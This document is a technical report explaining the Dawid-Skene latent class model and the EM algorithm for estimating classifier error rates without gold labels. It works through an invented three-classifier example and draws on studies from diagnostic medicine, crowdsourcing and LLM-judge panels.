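# Estimating classifier accuracy without true labels: the Dawid-Skene model and the EM algorithm

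## The problem and the Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model is a statistical model for data in which several classifiers have labelled the same items, their labels conflict, and nobody knows the true labels. An analyst can use it to estimate, from the pattern of agreement and disagreement alone, how often and in which direction each classifier errs, and how probable each label is for each item. A classifier is anything that assigns a label to an item, such as a doctor reading an X-ray, a crowd worker tagging a sentence, a laboratory test, a program, or a language model grading another model's output. An item is one case that needs a label, and its true label is its correct class.

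Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give cost, risk to the patient and ethics as reasons why answer keys are often missing. They report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a reference method that makes no errors. Using one of the classifiers as the answer key, say the most senior doctor, makes everyone else's error rates wrong, because each mistake the senior doctor makes counts against whoever got that case right.

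### Sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index

Most of what follows uses two classes, positive and negative. The prevalence, p, is the share of items whose true label is positive. Two numbers describe a classifier. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it labels an item positive when the true label is positive. Its specificity, t, is the probability that it labels an item negative when the true label is negative. The share of items it labels correctly is ps + (1 − p)t, which depends on the collection of items as well as the classifier.

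Because of that dependence, a single percentage can mislead badly. A program that ignores its input and returns "positive" at random nine times out of ten has s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, yet it will be right 82% of the time on a collection where 90% of the items are positive. The Youden index, J = s + t − 1, corrects for this. It is 0 for this program and any other that ignores its input, 1 for a perfect classifier, and negative for one that does worse than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a classifier with J = −1, which is always wrong, produces labels that carry as much information as perfect ones if one knows to reverse them.

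With more than two classes, the same information goes into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. The entry in row k and column l is the probability that the classifier returns label l for an item of class k, so each row sums to 1. For two classes, the rows are (s, 1 − s) and (1 − t, t), where s is the sensitivity and t is the specificity.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

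Without true labels, we can still compute how often classifiers agree, and people who build labelled data sets have long treated high agreement as proof of quality. Passonneau and Carpenter give several reasons to distrust agreement. Classifiers agree when they make the same mistake, so two that are always wrong on a two-class task agree on every item. If two classifiers are each right on 80% of two-class items and their errors are independent, they agree on the wrong label for 4% of the items.

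Agreement can also be low when accuracy is high. The usual statistics correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for instance, is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate that two classifiers with the same label frequencies would reach by chance. If 95% of the items belong to one class, C is large, and even a few disagreements make kappa low. Passonneau and Carpenter compute a kappa of −0.053 for two annotators who are each 90% accurate on such data. Their calculation is slightly off because it uses 90% as the rate of agreement. Two classifiers with independent errors would agree on only 82% of these items, and kappa would be about 0.25. Few annotation projects would be satisfied with even 0.25, though both classifiers are 90% accurate.

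Agreement is also measured between two classifiers, so if they disagree on a quarter of the items, the rate doesn't show which one is wrong more often. Finding out requires at least a third classifier, and three are enough if their errors are independent.

### Where the model came from and who uses it

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed their model for patient records, in which many entries are subject to measurement error. Two doctors can take the same patient's history and write down different answers, with no "true" response on file to show which is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* presents a way to estimate each doctor's error rates without the true responses. It uses the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and re-estimating the error rates, and which the abstract describes as "slow but sure".

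Dawid and Skene's example data concern 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists graded each patient's health on a four-point scale from a standard form. The first anaesthetist graded the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, for a total of seven ratings per patient and 315 in all. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, include the data in rater, their software package for fitting the model. They also point out that with two classes the model reduces to one that Hui and Walter described in 1980 for diagnostic tests. Epidemiologists call that version a latent class model because the true class is not observed.

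Medical researchers still use the Dawid-Skene model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* is a recent study of how to check such a model when no gold standard test exists. The model is also widely used in crowdsourcing, where many paid or volunteer workers label data for machine learning. A survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, places it among the most influential models in that field. The classifiers can also be computer programs, as in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which applies the model to programs that detect seizures in newborn babies.

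More recently, researchers have applied the model to panels of language models that act as judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each judge from yes-or-no verdicts, without gold labels, and then measures how uncertain each item's true label remains. *CARE* (2026) uses Dawid-Skene as a baseline in experiments with panels of 11 to 20 language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for labeling text with several language models, recommends Dawid-Skene when the models label the same items and each may have its own systematic bias.

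### The model as a recipe for producing data

The model describes how a table of answers could be generated. Each item has a true label, which is positive with probability p. Given the true label, the classifiers answer independently. Classifier j answers "positive" with probability s_j if the true label is positive, and "negative" with probability t_j if it is negative. The table records the answers but not the true labels.

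An invented example will serve for the rest of the report. There are 5,000 items, of which 40% are truly positive, and three classifiers:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Share of items correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

A and B have the same Youden index but err in opposite directions, and C is clearly worse. Three classifiers with two possible answers each can produce eight patterns. The recipe gives the counts below, where each pattern lists the answers of A, B and C in that order and 1 means positive.

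| Pattern (A, B, C) | Items | of which truly positive | of which truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1,026 | 1,008 | 18 |
| 110 | 474 | 432 | 42 |
| 101 | 414 | 252 | 162 |
| 100 | 486 | 108 | 378 |
| 011 | 184 | 112 | 72 |
| 010 | 216 | 48 | 168 |
| 001 | 676 | 28 | 648 |
| 000 | 1,524 | 12 | 1,512 |

An analyst sees only the first two columns. The problem is to recover as much as possible of the last two, which the recipe discards. The counts are exact expected values, to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real draw of 5,000 items, the counts would vary around these values, typically by about 29 items either way in the first row.

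### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers as a function of the parameters p, s and t. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the parameter values that maximize it.

Take one item and write x_j = 1 if classifier j answered "positive" and x_j = 0 if it answered "negative". There are two ways in which the item could have produced its answers, one for each true label, and their probabilities add:

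$$P(x) = p\prod_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{x_j}(1-s_j)^{1-x_j} \;+\; (1-p)\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-t_j)^{x_j}\,t_j^{1-x_j}$$

The exponents select the factor s_j if classifier j answered "positive" and 1 − s_j if it did not. For the pattern 101, the first term is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0504 and the second is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0324. Their sum is 0.0828, and multiplying it by 5,000 gives the 414 in the table.

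Items are independent of one another, so the likelihood of the whole table is the product of P(x) over all n items. Two items with the same pattern contribute the same factor. As Pullin and colleagues note, the product can therefore run over patterns:

$$L(p,s,t) = \prod_{x} P(x)^{\,n_x}$$

where n_x is the number of items with pattern x. In the example, 5,000 factors collapse into eight. The table of counts therefore holds everything that the model can use, and it makes no difference which item was which.

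With K classes the prevalence becomes a list of shares p_1, …, p_K that sum to 1, and each classifier has its own confusion matrix, with entries θ_jkl for the probability that classifier j returns l when the true class is k. Real data are also untidier than the example. A crowd worker labels a few hundred items out of many thousands, and the first anaesthetist rated everybody three times. Counting handles both complications. Let c_ijl be the number of times that classifier j gave label l to item i. Then

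$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{j=1}^{m}\prod_{l=1}^{K} \theta_{jkl}^{\,c_{ijl}}$$

If a classifier skipped the item, all its counts are 0, so its factors equal 1 and don't affect the product. If it answered three times, it contributes three factors.

Leaving out a missing answer is harmless only if its absence carries no information, and it does carry information when a worker skips confusing cases. The model also treats a worker's repeated answers to the same item as independent draws from the same confusion matrix, although a doctor who misreads a form once may well misread it again a month later. Pullin and colleagues follow the original analysis in leaving out any effect of time on the first anaesthetist's ratings.

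The full model also has many parameters. Each row of a confusion matrix has K − 1 free entries, so five anaesthetists and four grades require 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 error parameters. With three more for the class shares, we must estimate 63 parameters from 315 ratings of 45 patients.

One solution is the one-coin model, which gives each classifier a single accuracy for all classes and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other classes. One biased coin per classifier decides whether each answer is right, whereas the full two-class model needs two, one for positive items and one for negative. For the anaesthetists, the one-coin model has 8 parameters. An intermediate model, which Pullin and colleagues call class-conditional, has 23, because it allows a separate accuracy for each class but still spreads the errors evenly. In the invented example, the one-coin model would be correct for C, whose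 sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, but wrong for A and B.

### What the model takes for granted

The model makes three assumptions that real data can violate. The first is that a classifier's error rates are the same for every item of a given class. Walter and Irwig mention mammography, where breast tissue changes with age and the error rates may change with it. Items vary in difficulty in nearly every labelling task, so *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds item-level effects to the model.

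The second assumption is conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one classifier's answer carries no information about another's. The answers can still be correlated overall, because both classifiers follow the truth to some extent. In the example, A answers "positive" on 79% of the items that B called positive and on only 29% of those that B called negative. Among the 2,000 truly positive items, this correlation disappears. A answers "positive" on 1,440 of the 1,600 that B got right and on 360 of the 400 that B missed, which is 90% in both cases. Under this assumption, the model attributes all the agreement between classifiers to the true label. If two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the model will count their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. This is a serious concern for language models trained on much the same text.

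The third assumption is that the items are drawn independently, with the same class probabilities. Consecutive seconds of a single recording fit this assumption poorly, because a seizure in one second makes a seizure in the next far more likely.

All three presuppose that a true label exists. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that labels can be fairly subjective in medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and the judging of art. The model will still return error rates in such cases, but they will measure how often each classifier departs from whatever hidden grouping best explains the answers. We cannot tell from the likelihood whether that grouping should count as the truth.

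### The circularity

If we knew the true labels, we could calculate the accuracies by counting. Of the 2,000 truly positive items, A answered "positive" on 1,008 + 432 + 252 + 108 = 1,800, so its sensitivity is 0.9. Dawid and Skene treat this easy case first.

If somebody supplied the accuracies and the prevalence instead, Bayes' rule would give the labels, or at least their probabilities. The posterior, the probability that an item is positive given the classifiers' answers, is the first term of P(x) divided by the whole of P(x). Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with a prevalence of 0.2 and three annotators, two of whom answer "positive" while the third answers "negative". The first two have sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.65 and specificities of 0.6 and 0.7, so they raise many false alarms. The third has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The two terms are

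0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for a positive item, and

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for a negative one.

The posterior is 0.00975/0.08655, or about 0.11. A majority of the annotators voted "positive", and the item is probably negative.

In practice, neither the true labels nor the classifiers' accuracies are known. Estimating either one requires the other, so the EM algorithm starts from a guess at one of them.

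### Grading against the majority

Most people's first idea for escaping the circle is to let the classifiers vote, to take the majority's label as the truth, and to grade each classifier against it. In the example the majority calls 2,098 items positive and 2,902 negative. As a labelling method this works fairly well. The vote is right on 4,510 of the 5,000 items, or 90.2%, which is better than any of the three alone. As an answer key it is biased:

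| Classifier | True s | s against majority | True t | t against majority | True J | J against majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.7 | 0.745 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.803 | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.7 | 0.728 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.774 | 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.4 | 0.541 |

Majority voting overestimates the accuracy of all three classifiers, because each one's own vote helps decide the label it is scored against. The weakest, C, gains the most. A and B disagree on 1,300 items. C casts the deciding vote on all of them, so it is scored as correct on all 1,300, although it is truly correct on only 910. This adds 390 to its count of correct answers. On the other 3,700 items, A and B outvote C whenever it differs from them, which lowers its count by a net 40. The overall gain of 350 raises C's estimated accuracy to 77%, compared with its true accuracy of 70%.

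The same effect appears in real data, though less neatly. Walter and Irwig analyse chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers checked the X-rays for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. Judged against the majority vote, the readers missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of the positive cases, while the fitted model estimates that they missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. Their false-positive rates were 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3% against the majority and 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% in the model. The readers therefore look much better at finding the condition when judged by the vote than by the model, and slightly worse at ruling it out. The size of the correction is far from certain, because only about 5% of the men had the condition, which leaves the model's estimates of the missed cases with standard errors between 11 and 17 percentage points.

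The majority-vote estimates of p, s and t also fit the data poorly. In the invented example, substituting them into the formula for P(x) predicts that A, B and C will be unanimous on about 2,920 items, but they were unanimous on only 2,550. The estimates overstate the classifiers' accuracy, so they predict too little disagreement. The likelihood is lower at these estimates than at the true parameters by a factor of about e^62.

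## How agreement reveals accuracy

An analyst can estimate the classifiers' accuracies without using a majority vote or any other set of reference labels. If the classifiers are conditionally independent given the true label, they can agree more often than chance only because their outputs depend on that label. The size of the excess depends on how strongly each classifier's output is related to the true label. With three classifiers, the analyst can use a little algebra to calculate the sensitivities, specificities and prevalence from that excess.

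### The covariance of two classifiers

Let r be a classifier's positive rate, the share of all items that it labels positive. An analyst can read r off the table of counts. A labels 2,400 of the 5,000 items positive, so r_A = 0.48, and in the same way r_B = 0.38 and r_C = 0.46. The rate mixes the two classes, r = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t), and rearranging this gives

$$s = r + (1-p)J, \qquad 1-t = r - pJ$$

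A classifier's rate of answering "positive" is (1 − p)J above its average on truly positive items and pJ below its average on truly negative items. A classifier that only guesses has J = 0, so it answers "positive" at the same rate on both.

The covariance of two classifiers' answers is the share of items that both label positive, minus the product of their positive rates. It measures how much more often they both answer "positive" than two unrelated classifiers with the same rates would. Equivalently, it is the average over all items of (x_A − r_A)(x_B − r_B), with the answers x coded 1 and 0 as before. Conditional independence lets us average the two factors separately within each class. Among positive items the averages are (1 − p)J_A and (1 − p)J_B, and among negative items they are −pJ_A and −pJ_B. Weighting the classes by their shares, we get

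$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B) = p(1-p)^2J_AJ_B + (1-p)p^2J_AJ_B = p(1-p)\,J_AJ_B$$

In the example, A and B both answer "positive" on 1,500 items, a share of 0.30. Subtracting 0.48 × 0.38 = 0.1824 leaves a covariance of 0.1176. The true accuracies give the same covariance: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1176.

Agreement statistics look poor on imbalanced data because of the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the classes are equally common and 0.0475 when 95% of the items belong to one class, so the covariance of the same two classifiers is about a fifth as large in the second case.

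### Two classifiers leave a range of answers

Two classifiers have five unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity each, and the prevalence. Their table has four counts, and because the counts must add up to the number of items, only three are free. Walter and Irwig tabulate the balance for larger panels:

| Classifiers | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
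| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

The shortage has large practical effects. In the example, A and B both answer "positive" on 1,500 items, only A does on 900, only B does on 400, and neither does on 2,200. Every row below reproduces those four counts exactly, up to rounding:

| Prevalence | s of A | t of A | s of B | t of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | 1 | 0.710 | 1 | 0.846 |
| 0.38 | 0.789 | 0.710 | 1 | 1 |
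| 0.40 (the truth) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.846 |
| 0.50 | 0.816 | 0.856 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 0.608 | 0.789 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

Any prevalence from 0.267 to 0.608 fits the data, even if we assume both classifiers are better than chance. Either A or B could be perfect. More items would not narrow this range, because all these solutions predict the same proportions.

With only two classifiers, the analyst has to add assumptions, and each common assumption picks out one row. Treating B as the gold standard gives a prevalence of 0.38. Walter and Irwig describe a method for breast screening with two tests that assumes neither test gives false positives. Applied here, it gives a prevalence of 0.608, about 50% higher than the true 0.40. Walter had already argued for a third observer in *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* (1984), on the grounds that error rates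 can be estimated from three fallible observers but not from two.

### Solving for three classifiers

Three classifiers supply three positive rates and three covariances, which makes six numbers. The seventh comes from the one statistic that involves all three at once, the third central moment, which is the average of (x_A − r_A)(x_B − r_B)(x_C − r_C). The same reasoning as before gives its value:

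$$M = p(1-p)^3J_AJ_BJ_C - (1-p)p^3J_AJ_BJ_C = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,J_AJ_BJ_C$$

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, derive an equivalent formula for answers coded as +1 and −1. Everything on the left-hand side of these equations is observable. In the example the covariances are 0.1176 for A and B, 0.0672 for A and C, and 0.0672 for B and C. To compute M from the counts, we use the share of items that all three label positive, 1,026/5,000 = 0.2052, together with the shares for each pair, which are 0.30, 0.288 and 0.242:

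M = 0.2052 − 0.48 × 0.242 − 0.38 × 0.288 − 0.46 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.48 × 0.38 × 0.46 = 0.009408.

Now write g for J√(p(1 − p)), so that the covariance of any two classifiers is simply the product of their g values. Multiplying two covariances that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves g_A squared:

$$g_A^2 = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{cov}(A,C)}{\mathrm{cov}(B,C)} = \frac{0.1176 \times 0.0672}{0.0672} = 0.1176$$

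So g_A = 0.343, and the same calculation gives g_B = 0.343 and g_C = 0.196. A and B therefore have the same Youden index, and C's is 4/7 as large. The rates and covariances alone don't determine the prevalence, because any value between 0.303 and 0.551 fits them if the accuracies are adjusted to match.

The third moment settles the matter. Dividing M by the product of the three g values cancels the Youden indices and leaves a quantity that depends only on p:

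$$R = \frac{M}{g_Ag_Bg_C} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 0.408$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+4}}\right) = 0.4$$

R is positive when positives are the minority, zero when the classes are equal, and negative when positives are the majority. This is because the rarer class lies further from the average. At a prevalence of 0.4, for example, A's average answer is 0.42 above its overall mean on positive items and 0.28 below it on negative items. Cubing preserves the direction of this asymmetry, but the squaring in the covariance removes it.

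The remaining parameters follow by substitution. Dividing each g by √0.24 gives J = 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 for A, B and C. For A, s = 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.9 and 1 − t = 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.2, so t = 0.8. The same calculation gives s = 0.8 and t = 0.9 for B, and s = t = 0.7 for C. We have now recovered all seven parameters without any true labels.

Applied to the real counts from the three X-ray readers, the formulas give covariances of 0.0236, 0.0287 and 0.0232, an R of 3.93 and a prevalence of 5.4%. They also give the same rates of missed cases that Walter and Irwig obtained by maximizing the likelihood numerically. The two methods agree because, with seven unknowns and seven free numbers, the solution reproduces the observed proportions exactly, and no other parameter values can then have a higher likelihood.

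If the panel includes a guesser, its covariance with the others is zero, so the formula for g_A divides by zero and the analyst is left with only two useful classifiers. In a finite sample, noise in the covariances can also push a solution outside the range from 0 to 1 or leave no real solution. The analyst then has to maximize the likelihood numerically within that range.

### The mirror solution

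The equations determine only the square of g_A, so g_A can be positive or negative. The three covariances in the example are all positive, so the three g values must have the same sign, but either sign works. If we choose the negative roots, R becomes −0.408 and the prevalence becomes 0.6. A then has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1, B has 0.1 and 0.2, and C has 0.3 and 0.3. This is the original solution with the class names swapped, so every classifier now does worse than chance. In general, if (p, s, t) fits the data, then (1 − p, 1 − t, 1 − s) fits equally well.

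Statisticians call this label swapping. Both solutions predict the same counts, so no amount of data can distinguish them, and the analyst has to make an assumption. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. Knowing that one particular classifier has a positive Youden index is also enough, because the signs of its covariances with the others then show which of them are better than random.

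Either assumption is safe for three trained radiologists, but less so for trick questions on which most people share a misconception. The model would then fit the answers well but reverse the labels, and the classifiers who answered correctly would appear inaccurate.

### What a fourth classifier adds

Estimating the model with three classifiers uses all seven numbers, leaving none to test the assumptions. Among the X-ray readers, for example, reader 2 comes out worst. Walter and Irwig suggest that reader 2 may be less accurate, may use different criteria, or may only look worse because readers 1 and 3 share errors. The model fits the counts perfectly whichever explanation is true.

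With four classifiers there are 15 free numbers and 9 unknowns, which leaves 6 to spare. We can see where they come from. The six covariances have to come from only four g values, so for classifiers A, B, C and D,

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{cov}(C,D) = \mathrm{cov}(A,C)\,\mathrm{cov}(B,D) = \mathrm{cov}(A,D)\,\mathrm{cov}(B,C)$$

which is two conditions. The four third moments must all imply the same prevalence, which adds three more, and the statistic that involves all four classifiers gives the last. Walter and Irwig recommend a goodness-of-fit test on these spare numbers, which compares the observed counts with those that the fitted model predicts. They warn that it may have little power to detect a problem and that a poor fit can have causes other than shared errors.

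For larger panels, the covariances fit conveniently in a square matrix with one row and one column per classifier. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) showed that under conditional independence, the off-diagonal entries match those of a rank-one matrix, in which each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Those numbers are the g values. Ten classifiers have 45 covariances but only ten g values, so averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of noise.

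The diagonal holds each classifier's own variance, r(1 − r), which for A is 0.2496 instead of the 0.1176 that the multiplication table requires. Parisi and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and solve the resulting linear equations for the missing diagonal. The leading eigenvector of the completed matrix is then proportional to the Youden indices. This eigenvector is a list of numbers that standard software can compute, and sorting it ranks the classifiers without using labels or the prevalence. A cartel, a group of classifiers that follow some target other than the truth, shows up as a second component in the matrix.

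Converting a ranking into actual sensitivities requires the prevalence. Epidemiologists sometimes know it from other sources, and then rates and covariances are sufficient. Otherwise, Jaffe and colleagues offer two methods. The first fits R to all the third moments at once by least squares. The second tries a range of prevalences, calculates the accuracies each implies, and keeps the prevalence with the highest likelihood. The second method was more accurate in their simulations with ten classifiers. The first method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if the prevalence were estimated from the true labels. Both papers also use their results as starting points for the EM algorithm.

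### How much independence contributes

All of these equations depend on conditional independence. Without it, each class can have its own arbitrary distribution over the eight patterns, which takes seven free numbers. Together with the prevalence, that makes 15 unknowns for three classifiers, against the same 7 observed numbers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies panels of language models without this assumption and proves that their answers carry no information about the prevalence. If the eight patterns occur in the same proportions among positive items as among negative ones, the model can reproduce the observed counts whether the prevalence is 1% or 99%.

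In that scenario the classifiers agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, as could happen when several language models react to the same superficial feature of a text. Chen and colleagues show that the scenario can't be ruled out just by assuming that positive items tend to receive at least as many positive answers as negative items do, because it satisfies that assumption with equality.

Outside information about accuracy helps. If a separate check shows that A's sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.75, the prevalence in the example must lie between (0.48 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 = 0.31 and 0.48/0.85 = 0.56. This range is wide, but it holds however strongly the classifiers' errors depend on one another.

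### Two tests in two populations

An analyst with only two classifiers can sometimes get the missing equations from a second group of items. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) consider two tests given to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are six unknowns: four accuracies and two prevalences. Each population's table of results contributes three free numbers, which gives six equations.

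Their example compares the tine test for tuberculosis with the standard Mantoux test. Both are skin tests on the arm.

| Population | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

A test's positive rate differs between the two populations by its Youden index, J, times the difference in prevalence. The Mantoux rate rises from 3.2% in the school district to 69.4% in the sanatorium, and the tine rate from 4.1% to 69.9%. These increases are nearly equal, so the tests' Youden indices must be too. The covariance of the two tests is 0.024 in the school district and 0.186 in the sanatorium. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two increases cancels the Youden indices and leaves two equations for the two prevalences.

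The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated sensitivity and specificity are 96.6% and 99.3% for the Mantoux test, and 96.9% and 98.4% for the tine test. Hui and Walter compared these estimates with results from 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them, against an estimated 3.4%, and the tine test missed 3.3%, against an estimated 3.1%. The agreement is encouraging, but the 362 patients come from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and because they all had tuberculosis, their results cannot be used to check the specificities.

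The method fails if the two prevalences are equal, because the second table then repeats the first. It also gives wrong answers if the tests perform differently in the two places. A skin test might well detect established disease in sanatorium patients more easily than recent infection in schoolchildren, and the estimates use all six numbers, leaving none to check for such a difference.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the same formulas to machine-learning classifiers, with separate data centres or regions as the populations. When there is only one population, they split it by clustering the items. This is risky because clustering groups items with similar features, and classifiers usually make different errors on items with different features, so a classifier is unlikely to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both clusters.

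Slote and Lee's way of choosing between the mirror solutions also falls short. The formulas contain a square root whose sign the analyst must choose, and Slote and Lee choose the sign that gives probabilities between 0 and 1. But if one solution lies in that range, so does its mirror image, since each parameter is replaced by 1 minus another. Hui and Walter require the standard test to have a positive Youden index, which does settle the choice.

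### More than two classes

With K classes, m classifiers have (K − 1)(mK + 1) unknowns, and their joint labels give K^m − 1 independent frequencies from which to estimate them. With four classes, two classifiers have 27 unknowns and 15 frequencies, while three have 39 unknowns and 63 frequencies. Walter and Irwig conclude that at least three classifiers are needed for any number of classes.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free probabilities in the distribution of answers can rule out recovering the unknowns, but it cannot guarantee that they can be recovered. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites an example in which items belong to three hidden classes and four classifiers give yes-or-no answers. The model has 14 unknowns and the distribution has 15 free probabilities. However, the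 distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same distribution.

A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a real guarantee for three classifiers. It uses the Kruskal rank of a confusion matrix, the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, which means that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks satisfy

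$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2K + 2$$

and every class has a positive share, the distribution of answers determines all the confusion matrices and the class shares, up to the naming of the classes. With K classes there are K! possible namings, or 24 for a four-point scale.

For two classes the right-hand side is 6, so each classifier needs Kruskal rank 2. Its rows (s, 1 − s) and (1 − t, t) are independent unless s = 1 − t, that is, unless J = 0. Kruskal's condition therefore reduces to requiring that none of the three classifiers is a guesser. For four grades the threshold is 10, and three classifiers of full rank reach 12. If one of them treats the two worst grades identically, two of its rows are equal, its rank drops to 1, and the total falls to 9. The theorem then no longer applies, because only two classifiers are left to tell those grades apart.

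Allman and colleagues show that when the numbers of classes and labels allow the condition to hold, it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would satisfy it with probability 1. They also extend the theorem to larger panels by treating groups of classifiers as single ones. If the classifiers give only yes-or-no answers, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 of them are enough for K classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three classifiers for two classes and five for three or four. All these results assume the number of classes is known.

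Crowdsourcing projects would prefer to use only pairs of classifiers, because any three given workers may have few items in common. Jaffe and colleagues tried to do this with yes-or-no questions that split the classes into two groups, such as "class 1 or not?". They prove that the positive rates and covariances from all such splits do not determine the full confusion matrices. For example, suppose three classes are equally common. If a classifier's chances of labelling class 1 as 2, class 2 as 3 and class 3 as 1 each rise by a small amount, and its chances of the reverse errors each fall by the same amount, its confusion matrix changes but its sensitivity and specificity stay the same for every split.

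The proof assumes that classifiers remain independent after merging classes, which is generally false. Among items outside class 1, two classifiers that both tend to mistake class 2 for class 1 will make that mistake on the same items. The limitation still holds without this assumption. Multiplying row k of every confusion matrix by the square root of p_k lets us write the table of joint answers for any two classifiers as a product of their scaled matrices. Rotating all the scaled matrices by the same small amount changes the class shares and the error rates but none of the products. In the two-class example, these rotations produce the range of prevalences from 0.303 to 0.551.

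Requiring probabilities to be nonnegative can rule out the rotation. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) uses this requirement to recover the confusion matrices from pairs of classifiers alone. In the ideal case, each class has a specialist who always recognizes it and never gives its label to an item from another class. The specialists' matrices then contain zeros, and any rotation would make some of them negative. If the specialists are only nearly perfect, the estimates are approximate, and their error grows with the specialists' error. One very good classifier can serve as the specialist for every class, provided it shares enough items with each of the others.

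### Priors and human labels in place of a third classifier

Some analysts who have only two classifiers and one population use prior knowledge to supply the missing information. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) did this for 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal who had two tests for Strongyloides, an intestinal parasite. Stool examination found it in 24.7% of them and a blood test in 77.2%. Experts gave plausible ranges for the sensitivity and specificity of each test, such as 5% to 45% for the sensitivity of stool examination, and the paper combined these ranges with the counts.

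The estimated prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. Widening all the experts' ranges by 10 percentage points lowered the bottom of that interval to 41%. The data barely changed the intervals for some of the parameters. For the specificity of the blood test, the interval was 31% to 96% before the analysis and 36% to 95% after it. Readers can compare these intervals to see how much of the result comes from the experts.

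For *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,278 code comments in which programmers mention an AI tool. They had two language models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super, sort the comments by the task the AI had helped with, using seven labels that included "false positive" for comments that don't really concern AI use. The models agreed on 23,497 comments and disagreed on 11,781. The researchers then combined the two models' labels using the Dawid-Skene model.

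By Walter and Irwig's formula, seven classes and two classifiers give 90 unknowns but only 48 free numbers to estimate them from. One exact fit treats Gemma as always correct and attributes all 11,781 disagreements to Nemotron, and another does the reverse. Both fits have the same likelihood. Al Mujahid and colleagues rely on starting values for EM set from 400 human-labelled comments, and on mild priors that favour correct answers. Since plain EM stays at any exact fit it reaches, the final estimates depend heavily on the starting values.

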